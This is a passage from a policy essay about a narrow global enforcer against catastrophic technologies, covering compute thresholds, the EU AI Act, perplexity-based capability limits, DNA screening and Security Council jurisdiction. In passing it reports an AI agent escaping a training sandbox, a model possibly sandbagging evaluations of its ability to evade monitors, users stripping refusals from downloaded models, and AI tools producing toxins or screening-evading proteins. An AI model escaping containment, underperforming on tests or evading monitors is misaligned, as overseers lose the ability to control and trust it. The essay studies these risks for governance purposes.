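The most serious objection to separation is that experts can be slow or too close to the people they regulate. In 1999 a doctor petitioned the DEA to tighten controls on painkillers that combine hydrocodone, an opioid, with milder drugs. The DEA asked for the health department's view in 2004. The department advised against the change in 2008 and reversed its position only at the end of 2013. The stricter rules took effect in October 2014, and prescriptions fell by 22 per cent over the next year. Tens of thousands of Americans died from prescription opioids while the agencies deliberated, though hydrocodone was involved in only some of the deaths.

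The health department had reasonable grounds for caution, since patients in pain would find it harder to get relief. But it deals with doctors and drug companies, while the DEA deals with overdoses and theft, and in this case the DEA was right sooner than the department's scientists. A body of AI researchers or virologists with a veto over a global enforcer might make the same mistake about its own field. The damage could be much worse, and nobody would be able to correct it fifteen years later.

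Separating listing from enforcement also makes it easy to avoid blame. After the coca decision, the expert committee could blame the wording of the convention, and the Commission could blame the committee. American officials did something similar with marijuana for decades. A single agency that did both jobs would at least have no other body to blame.

These are reasons to limit the experts' power to delay more than reasons to abolish their role. The enforcer could list a suspected danger immediately for a short fixed period, which only the expert body could extend. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar thirty-day rule, but the governments in charge of the enforcer confirm the listing. If the experts missed their deadline, the decision could go to a second panel instead of being settled by default.

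Experts could judge a whole class of chemicals by testing a random sample. If chemists tested 300 fentanyl-related substances chosen at random and found no harmless ones, they could be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of the class was harmless. That might justify a ban on the class. The ban could still cover up to 240,000 harmless chemicals, so the experts would also need the power to exempt individual chemicals quickly when somebody produced evidence that they were harmless. The enforcer should have no say over who gets samples for these tests.

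## General-purpose AI and the difficulty of listing an enabling capability

A chemist can test whether a fentanyl variant acts as an opioid, but no comparable test exists for a general-purpose AI model, because the same model may help one user look for an antibiotic and another look for a poison. Such a model is an enabling capability, a tool or skill that makes many technologies possible, including harmful ones.

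In Bostrom's urn metaphor, each invention is a separate ball with its own colour. If catastrophic danger comes from separate inventions, a narrow global enforcer can list the dangerous ones, the black balls, and leave the rest alone. If it comes from enabling capabilities, a short list would miss much of the danger, and a list long enough to catch it would include tools that hospitals, factories and most laboratories use.

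### Dangerous things and general tools

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses software that proposes new drug molecules and normally penalizes any that seem likely to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, its scientists made the software reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours on the company's own server, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, as Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). These included the nerve agent VX, which was not in the training data, and many new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The scientists did not make any of the molecules, and turning a predicted toxin into a working weapon would take much more work.

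No control list could have included the new molecules, because nobody had thought of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by banning any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, but then an enforcer has to judge motive again. An enforcer could list the software instead, but the company uses it to look for treatments for neglected diseases, and the scientists made it dangerous mainly by reversing one part of a scoring formula.

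Banning general tools to prevent a few dangerous uses can block a lot of harmless research. Suppose, for illustration, that science has 100 general tools, every project combines three of them, and 10 of the 161,700 possible combinations lead to catastrophe. An enforcer that could recognize those ten combinations as people assembled them would need to forbid only those ten. An enforcer that could only ban tools might have to ban a different one from each dangerous combination. Banning ten tools would rule out 27 per cent of all combinations, nearly all of them harmless.

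Real technologies lie between these extremes. Most of the danger of nuclear weapons comes from the fissionable material, and most of the danger of mirror life from one organism. Bostrom uses both pictures. Laser isotope separation is close to a black ball, but he is also suspicious of any tool that makes biotechnology easier for amateurs. General-purpose AI is about as far towards the tool end as a technology can get, and governments have already tried to list it.

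### The EU's class of models with systemic risk

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) has a separate class for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and significantly affect the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because it could foreseeably harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition includes many risks that are not catastrophic.

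The Act presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It considers factors including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the Union have access to it, so its popularity can count as well as its abilities. The panel has much less power than WHO's drug experts, who can block a listing under the 1961 convention by not recommending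 it. The panel can raise an alarm, but the Commission both decides what goes on the list and enforces the rules.

A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons, and it can challenge the designation in the EU's courts. The Commission must publish the list of models in the class. It can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months.

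Companies can still sell a listed model, but they must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Companies have lighter duties for other general-purpose models, and the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. If a model is listed unnecessarily, the company therefore has to do some paperwork and testing, which makes a crude threshold easier to accept than it would be if listing meant a ban.

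These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A voluntary code of practice asked companies in the stricter class to assess four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026, so the system relied largely on cooperation for its first year. It can now fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

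The class has grown without any change in the law. Hardly any models exceeded 10²⁵ operations when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, but by June 2025 developers had announced more than thirty. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The Commission could keep the class small by raising the threshold as companies spend more on training. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

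The Act also defines "high-impact capabilities" in relative terms, as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model could leave the class just because its competitors had overtaken it. That may be reasonable for regulating a market, but a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2030. A narrow global enforcer would have to hold the level of danger fixed, which would mean lowering the threshold rather than raising it.

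### Why a computation threshold has to keep falling

A threshold on training computation is a proxy threshold because it uses a measurable quantity in place of a danger that nobody can measure directly. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a threshold that starts at C₀ must fall to C₀/rᵗ after t years to catch the same capability. It therefore reaches a lower level C₁ after log(C₀/C₁)/log r years.

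If r is 3, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty would have to drop from 10²⁴ operations to below 10²², where monitoring starts, in about 4.2 years, which would leave no room for the supervised band in between. The limit of 16 unmonitored chips would shrink to one in about 2.5 years.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years for 10²⁴ operations to become 10²² | Years for 16 chips to become one |
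|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Threefold | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Fivefold | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The EU's two thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²³ operations, are also a hundredfold apart. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a threshold meant to cover what 10²⁵ operations could produce in December 2023 would have to drop to 10²³ by early 2028. Every model that the guidelines count as general-purpose would then belong in the class for systemic risk.

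The table assumes that the rate stays constant, that it is the same for large and small training runs, and that the fall has no floor. The chip column also assumes that nobody trains for longer to make up for having fewer chips. (Better chips would not change it, because the treaty counts in units of one model of chip, Nvidia's H100.)

Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, an efficiency gain of nearly threefold a year. Their range for the halving time was five to fourteen months, equivalent to yearly gains of about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

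The research group Epoch AI uses a newer method, which puts models on a common scale of capability and then estimates how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better software. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on that scale rose almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. The score measures capability rather than efficiency, but if the contribution of software also doubled, a threefold yearly gain would have become ninefold, and the 4.2 years would shrink to 2.1.

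Other work suggests that small training runs improve more slowly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Their small experiments and a review of other research accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest seemed to come from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over earlier designs grows with computation. If they are right, it will take longer than the table implies before 16 chips are enough to produce dangerous capabilities, and the enforcer has more time to deal with small training runs than with large ones.

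Training-compute thresholds already look out of date for the most capable models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer operations than that to train, and often far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They included models that had advanced the frontier. The statute's total includes later fine-tuning, so whether it covers these models depends on how their operations are counted, but it may well miss some of the world's most capable models about a year after it became law.

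Lowering the limit would also prohibit harmless work, because a computation limit applies equally to efficient and wasteful training. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 is weak and fairly harmless by current standards. If the limit fell to 10²² operations, nobody could train another GPT-3 by the old method, even though the enforcer would be worried only about people using newer, more efficient ones. As the best methods improved, the limit would have to fall further and would prohibit more harmless work.

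### Limits on capability itself

A limit on what a model can do would not have to fall as training became more efficient. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words (or fragments of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. The expression in brackets is the "loss", which developers try to reduce during pretraining, the long first stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text.

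*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored roughly 0.99 on the logarithmic scale and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them.

Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. That makes some sense, since the danger of a model depends partly on how well others can defend themselves. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in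 *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where this limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The Canadian researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

One large advantage of perplexity for an enforcer is that developers can predict it. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. An inspector could therefore apply a limit before a run started, whereas most tests of capability need a finished model. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, who considers perplexity a much better measure than computation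 alone because so much recent progress has come from efficiency.

Predicting the score is different from predicting the model's capabilities. The same post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reaction to OpenAI's graph: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Scores are also hard to compare across developers, who split words into fragments differently and train on different data.

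Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The largest is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, scoring 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

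Anthropic competes with OpenAI and used its own measure, but OpenAI's graph supports the same point. As thezvi notes, the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. A developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, perhaps by saving some of the most useful text for a later stage of training. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. An enforcer that relied on this measure might therefore steer researchers towards dangerous work, which would be worse than missing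 some of it.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two suit a narrow mandate better because they concern particular dangers. Overall capability includes skill at medicine along with everything else, so a limit on it would restrain an excellent diagnostic model as readily as a dangerous one. A model that could diagnose rare cancers but could not evade its monitors would pass the evasion test. But developers can run such tests only after at least some of the training, and a model might deliberately do badly on them.

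Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that Congress was considering in early December 2026, none of them law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released, applying default-deny at that stage. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

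### Catching the danger at a later step

Many people would rather leave general-purpose tools unrestricted and control the steps that must follow their use. The atomic bomb is the best example. Even if an AI model explained every detail of a bomb to anyone who asked, the user would still need highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one weapon. An enforcer that controlled uranium and enrichment plants could leave the model and most of physics unrestricted.

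In biology the later step is weaker. Someone who wants to make a virus or a toxin usually has to order DNA, and many suppliers screen their orders. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins. They produced more than 70,000 variants with different sequences, intended to work like the originals, and existing screening software missed many of them. After the developers updated their software, it caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. The researchers worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been toxic.

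A 97 per cent success rate in screening is good, but the remaining risk also depends on how many people attempt an attack. If a general tool makes a hundred times as many people able to attempt one, screening has to stop 99 per cent of attempts to return the risk to its earlier level. At 97 per cent, the risk would be three times as high as before. This calculation treats each order as a separate attempt, but a patient attacker could try several suppliers, and most countries do not require suppliers to screen at all. Even so, the improvement in screening took only months and restricted nobody's research, whereas a list of forbidden protein-design methods would have stopped a great deal of medical work.

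A company that runs a model on its own servers can block requests for help with biological weapons and still answer other questions about biology. Anthropic added filters of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons. Some legitimate scientists get refusals, but they can complain, and the company can adjust the filter within days.

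Filters fail when anyone can download the model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B for download in 2025, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that its training took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. No company sees what people ask a downloaded model, users can remove its refusals with further training, and nobody can recall the copies. An enforcer that relied on filters would therefore have to judge the general tool itself, deciding before release whether it was safe to give away.

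Controls on deployment also do not cover what developers do with their own models before release. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last clearly more capable than the company's best public model. Constantin reports that one of OpenAI's agents escaped from a training sandbox, and that the company responded in September by pausing work on its strongest models, including tests. A check at release would have come too late to prevent the escape.

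How early an enforcer has to act depends on the danger. For nuclear bombs, it can wait until someone tries to obtain uranium, and for many biological weapons, it can at least inspect the order for DNA. A cyberattack needs no special material, so the last reliable check may be on access to the AI model. MIRI's drafters fear that an AI system will escape human control. This may happen while the developer is still training or testing the system, so an enforcer would have to judge the research before then.

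## Whether the power to classify is a power over science in general

If an AI system could escape human control during training, an enforcer would have to judge research as well as products. Critics fear that a body with this job would end up in charge of science. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. New technologies will keep appearing.
2. No fixed rule can sort the catastrophic ones from the rest.
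3. Somebody must therefore keep judging them.
4. Research is interconnected, and researchers avoid work that somebody might ban.
5. Whoever does the judging therefore shapes research well beyond the list.

Most of this is plausible, but "well beyond the list" could mean 1 per cent of science or nearly all of it, and the premises do not establish which.

### Testing the premises

Bostrom uses the word "technology" broadly enough to include "institutional designs, organizational techniques, ideologies, concepts, and memes", because an idea that led people to destroy civilization would be as bad as a machine that did. But if an enforcer's mandate used the word in the same sense, the enforcer could list a political movement as a dangerous technology. The mandate would need a much narrower definition.

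The claim that no fixed rule can sort technologies is plausible partly because nobody can predict discoveries. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) gives another reason in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions for causing a catastrophe. He used to think that their existence depended only on the laws of physics and the technology people already had. He now thinks it also depends on accidents of history, such as which antibodies human immune systems can make. For example, hardly anyone born since countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination, around 1980, is immune, so the same virus could kill far more people now than in 1960, and a rule written in 1960 would have had to anticipate this change.

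A government could still adopt a fixed list of dangerous technologies and accept its mistakes. Someone has to keep judging what belongs on the list only if those mistakes would be intolerable, as they would be for a technology that could end civilization. Even then, a conference could revise the list every five years. The conference would have less power than an office that revised the list daily, but new dangers would stay unlisted for longer.

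The evidence that researchers avoid controversial work is thin but fairly striking. In 2003 American politicians and a conservative campaign group attacked a long list of federally funded studies, many of them about sex or drug use. An attempt in the House of Representatives to cancel several grants failed by two votes. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed 82 of the scientists on the list. Although nobody had banned anything, about half said they now kept potentially controversial words out of their grant applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. Politicians had singled these people out, so other scientists probably reacted less.

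Restrictions can also affect work that remains legal. In 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated that American output in the field fell 35 to 40 per cent below the level expected without the policy. Output later recovered, partly because American scientists worked with partners abroad. Under a global enforcer, they would have no partners in countries with looser rules.

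It is harder to show that these effects amount to control over science in general. Suppose an enforcer's bans prevented 3,000 of the three million papers scientists publish each year, or 0.1 per cent. If cautious scientists dropped ten more papers for every one banned, the total loss would be 33,000, or 1.1 per cent. Scientists would have to drop about 500 papers for every one banned before half of all papers were lost.

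Bans could do more damage through the connections between fields. If a typical project draws on 30 earlier results and bans remove 0.1 per cent of all results at random, about 3 per cent of projects will lack something they need. If bans remove 1 per cent, about 26 per cent will. Researchers on many of these projects could find a substitute, so random bans would do less harm than these figures imply. But if the enforcer banned a tool that everybody uses, it would harm nearly every project.

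The last step of the argument is therefore the weakest. It holds only if the list contains enabling capabilities, rather than just a few end products such as mirror bacteria. The kind of list the enforcer writes depends on who decides what its mandate covers.

### Deciding one's own jurisdiction

Suppose an enforcer may act only against catastrophic technologies, and somebody invents a new way of editing genes. The enforcer has to decide whether the method is catastrophic, which also decides whether it has authority over the method, so in practice it can act against whatever it believes to be catastrophic. If its officials overestimate the danger, they will exceed their mandate while believing they are within it.

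A court that can overrule the enforcer would limit the enforcer's power, but the court would then have the last word on what counts as catastrophic. It would also have to decide which complaints it may hear. A second court set up to check the first would have the same power, and so would a third. The regress ends only if one body has the final say, or if several bodies check one another and none can act alone.

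The UN Security Council has faced this problem since 1945. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it "shall determine the existence of any threat to the peace" and decide what to do about it. The Charter does not define the term. Once the Council has found a threat, it can impose sanctions that every member state must apply, or authorize the use of force. Over time, it has applied the term to much more than wars between countries.

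| Year | What the Council called a threat to the peace | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The situation in Rhodesia under white-minority rule | Imposed sanctions |
| 1992 | The scale of human suffering in Somalia's civil war | Authorized military force |
| 1993 | Atrocities in the former Yugoslavia | Set up a criminal court |
| 2004 | The spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Ordered every country to pass laws |
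| 2014 | The Ebola outbreak in West Africa | Urged countries to help |

Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), argued that the UN Security Council had no power to create the tribunal. The trial judges refused to consider his argument. In October 1995 the appeal judges ruled that they could consider it, because any court has the power to determine its own jurisdiction, which lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. One appeal judge objected that it was unlawful for them to review the Council's decision.

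The appeal judges held that the Council has "a very wide discretion" under Article 39, but "not a totally unfettered discretion", because the Council must respect the Charter's purposes and principles. They noted that the wider the discretion, the less room a court has to review it. They upheld the Council's decision and did not need to work out where the limits lay, because a war was plainly going on.

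This was a weak check because the judges were ruling on the powers of the body that had created their court, and a different answer would have abolished the court. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, had said in 1971 that it had no power of judicial review over the decisions of UN bodies, though it would consider whether a decision was valid when a case required it.

Resolution 1540, from April 2004, is the closest the Council has come to acting as a narrow global enforcer. A few months earlier, the world had learned that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology abroad. The Council ordered every state to ban terrorists and other non-state groups from making or acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and to control related materials. India and some other countries complained that the Council's fifteen members were writing laws for every country.

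But the Council relied on existing treaties, arrangements and national control lists to define dangerous materials instead of writing its own list, and it left each country to write its own laws. It also gave the committee that monitors the resolution a term of only two years, though it has kept extending that term, most recently to November 2032.

In September 2014 the Council went further in what it called a threat but did much less in response. Its resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014), described the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak as a threat to international peace and security. The vote was unanimous, and a record 130 countries co-sponsored the resolution. The presidents of the three worst-affected countries had asked for international help. The Council encouraged, urged and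 called on governments to act, but did not order any of them to. The Global Observatory suggested that the Council was still expanding what counts as a threat.

On 13 December 2021, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have asked the UN to make climate risks a central part of preventing conflict. Ireland and Niger had proposed the resolution, which described the effects of climate change as "a key risk to global peace, security, and stability", according to Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021). The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* records 12 votes in favour, with Russia and India against and China abstaining. Niger's delegate had asked why the Council could adopt a resolution on Covid-19 but not one on climate. When a body judges the limits of its own mandate, the mandate tends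 to grow in this way, because each exception makes the next one look reasonable.

India objected to who would decide. According to the United Nations, its delegate did not want to hand the subject to the Council, which does not decide by consensus and, in his view, does not represent developing countries. Russia called the veto "a key piece of insurance". However, the veto stopped only the general resolution. PBS's *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security* notes that the Council had already mentioned the effects of warming in resolutions on Iraq and African countries. Krampe and de Coning, two researchers on climate and security, predicted that the UN's work on the subject would keep growing anyway.

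Courts have therefore done little to restrain the Council. Rival governments with vetoes have done more, and so has the Council's dependence on member states to carry out its orders. These restraints have little to do with the merits of a case. Ten weeks after the climate vote, for example, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine. An enforcer with similar vetoes would probably stay narrow, but it might also fail to stop a real catastrophe. A singleton with its own means of enforcement would face no vetoes and would not depend on member states.

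### Whether a veto can direct research

Defenders of a narrow enforcer can reply that it could only prohibit research. Like a film censor, who can ruin a film but not write one, an official who bans a line of research does not choose what scientists do instead.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gives this reply some support in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compares science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that many people put together in sight of one another. Whenever somebody fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. If one person directed all the helpers, the group could achieve no more than that person could alone. Polanyi concludes: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it".

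If Polanyi is right, an enforcer could not steer science towards its own goal, but it could do a great deal of harm. He mentions that the Soviet Union stopped research in genetics for 25 years. Biologists elsewhere carried on, so Soviet scientists could eventually learn from them, but after a global ban nobody would have the missing knowledge.

Polanyi's evidence against central planning is less relevant to a list of dangers. In 1945 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, agreed to identify neglected subjects that deserved more support, but its committees' recommendations were so vague that universities more or less ignored them. Those committees were trying to pick the most promising research, and recognizing a few very dangerous projects may be much easier.

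Polanyi also tells an anecdote that supports both sides. In January 1945 a radio programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The atomic bomb exploded a few months later. To prevent the bomb by restricting the theory behind it, an enforcer would have had to ban relativity in 1905, along with any other theory that might turn out to matter. But Polanyi notes that the bomb needed a dozen or more further discoveries. An enforcer could have allowed work on relativity and waited to act until fission was discovered in 1938, though it would then have had less than seven years before the first bomb.

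Polanyi's account of scientific authority is a bigger problem for an enforcer. Referees already reject papers and universities turn down applicants, and Polanyi admits that these gatekeepers sometimes suppress good unorthodox work. But each scientist understands only a tiny fraction of science and can judge only work in neighbouring fields. Their overlapping judgments together cover the whole, so authority is "established between scientists, not above them". A physicist can send a paper to another journal if one rejects it, but could not take the work elsewhere if a global enforcer banned it.

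The enforcer can also end up directing research if it uses its veto often enough. If a biologist has five ways to study a virus and the enforcer forbids four, it has chosen her method. Or it could approve her project only if she uses a weaker strain, moves to another laboratory or drops a foreign partner. Each condition may be sensible, but an official who sets enough of them is designing the experiment. The reply therefore works for a few outright bans but not for a large system of licences.

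### Power that nobody uses

The arithmetic about banned papers suggests that a short list would leave nearly all of science alone. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that this does not make scientists free. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her arbitrarily, even if they never do. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master may let him do whatever he likes, but who still has to keep the master happy.

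On this view, an enforcer with an uncontrolled power to classify would dominate even a botanist whose work it never interfered with. She would have reason to avoid certain questions, praise the right officials and keep her criticism to herself. The scientists Kempner studied behaved somewhat like this after their opponents lost a vote.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the enforcer will almost certainly leave botany alone, the botanist loses very little. This seems right about any given year, but a global enforcer might last for centuries. If people with wider ambitions have a 1 per cent chance of taking it over each year, they have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a hundred years. Over that period, even someone who cares only about probabilities should worry about powers that the present officials would never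 use.

Pettit argues that a law can restrict people without dominating them if they control it and can contest it. His view is therefore a better argument for limiting an enforcer than for having none.

### Fixed lists, caps, expiry dates and courts

A list that only a treaty amendment could change would leave the enforcer almost no discretion. It would suit fissionable material, which has hardly changed since 1945, but it would not cover a new danger until governments agreed to add it.

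A cap on the number of bans would achieve little by itself, since a single ban can cover millions of chemicals, as the fentanyl ban did. A better cap would limit the share of research that the bans affect, perhaps to 0.1 per cent of the world's research spending, or roughly $3 billion a year. An enforcer at its limit would have to drop its least convincing ban before adding another. But if every ban prevented a catastrophe, dropping one would be absurd, so the cap would need an exception for emergencies, and somebody would have to decide what counted as an emergency.

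Expiry dates help only if renewal takes some effort, as the old secrecy orders on patents show. Courts can check whether officials followed the rules and produced evidence, but judges are badly placed to say that an estimate of 1 in 100,000 should have been 1 in a million. Expiry dates and court review would work better together. If a ban lapsed after five years unless the enforcer persuaded a court to renew it, officials would have to defend their old decisions.

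All these limits work only if the enforcer obeys them, and a body that can stop anyone in the world can also stop its own judges. National governments obey courts partly because they need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who might otherwise refuse to cooperate. The Security Council similarly relies on member states for troops. An enforcer that relied on others for its money, staff and force would be easier to hold to its mandate than one with a robot army, though it would also be easier to obstruct.

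### Bostrom's critics and defenders

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that Bostrom says almost nothing about the disadvantages of stronger global governance, on the grounds that people already know them. Hanson thinks that anyone who looks for unfamiliar advantages should look for unfamiliar disadvantages too. He worries that "bad cases make bad law", and that it is hard to weigh the unlikely disasters that more government would prevent against those it would cause.

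Hanson also suspects that governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing their response to early fears about nanotechnology. If so, officials would be least reliable in the cases that are supposed to justify their power. He would rather improve governance first. He also doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable, because he had seen no data showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to. The lack of such data is not very reassuring, since a black ball would be a sudden break with the trend.

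Nielsen is more sympathetic to Bostrom. For most of his life he believed that society should pursue basic science aggressively and restrict only obviously harmful applications. He now doubts that this principle should hold forever, but he is "extremely uneasy" about how much power technological solutions give to the people who build technology.

He suggests that researchers try to design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while strongly guaranteeing privacy and the freedom to develop most science. He is hopeful because existing surveillance systems leave plenty of room for improvement. They have had little outside oversight, have rarely divided the work among people with different motives and have often faced no competition. A global enforcer could accept outside oversight and divide the work in this way, though competition would be difficult to arrange.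 Somebody would still have to define "beneficial" and decide which science the guarantee excludes.

Other critics, who put more trust in rapid progress, argue that a global government would have its own reasons to call inventions dangerous. New industries create newly rich people who want political influence, so rulers who want to stay in power may prefer a society that does not change. They could act on this preference without lying about every case, just by being a little quicker to see danger in inventions that threatened them. They would also have reason to develop dangerous weapons for their own use. This argument assumes that the enforcer governs people as well as technology, so it applies less to a small agency with no say over taxes or elections.

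Bostrom concedes that a world government could become a "single point of failure", and that if a harmful ideology captured it, political progress might end for good. He replies that his argument supports only limited powers, such as the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns.

That condition would exclude most political abuses in ordinary times, but it might not hold after a disaster. Bostrom expects that if "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. People in that mood would surely accept banning a hundred harmless research projects for every dangerous one.

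A broad power might still be worth having. *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that a world system of governance would significantly reduce the risk of extinction, including from new technologies. If that is right and the reduction is large, people might reasonably accept an enforcer that held back a lot of science. But they should judge it as a broad power rather than accept it on the promise that it would be narrow.

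### If the judge is a superintelligence

One of the main causes of overclassification is that human officials cannot tell harmless projects from dangerous ones. With much better forecasts, an AI Nanny of the kind Goertzel proposed could ban only the dangerous projects. It would also have no career to protect, so it need not fear blame as an official does. In the best case, its list of banned projects would be shorter than any that humans could safely write.

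Better forecasts would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the Nanny calculates, correctly, that a project would save 8,000 lives and has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 800 lives, so the project seems worth doing. But if the Nanny also counts a trillion future people who would then never be born, the expected loss rises to about 100,000 lives, and it should ban the project. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether to count such people.

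People would also find it hard to contest a ruling they could not understand. They could test the Nanny by asking it to predict the results of safe experiments. If it got 10,000 in a row right, they could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such questions was below about 0.03 per cent. That limit is still about 300 times higher than a one-in-a-million risk, which can be enough to justify a ban. The tests would also show little about whether the Nanny was honest when a ruling affected its own power.

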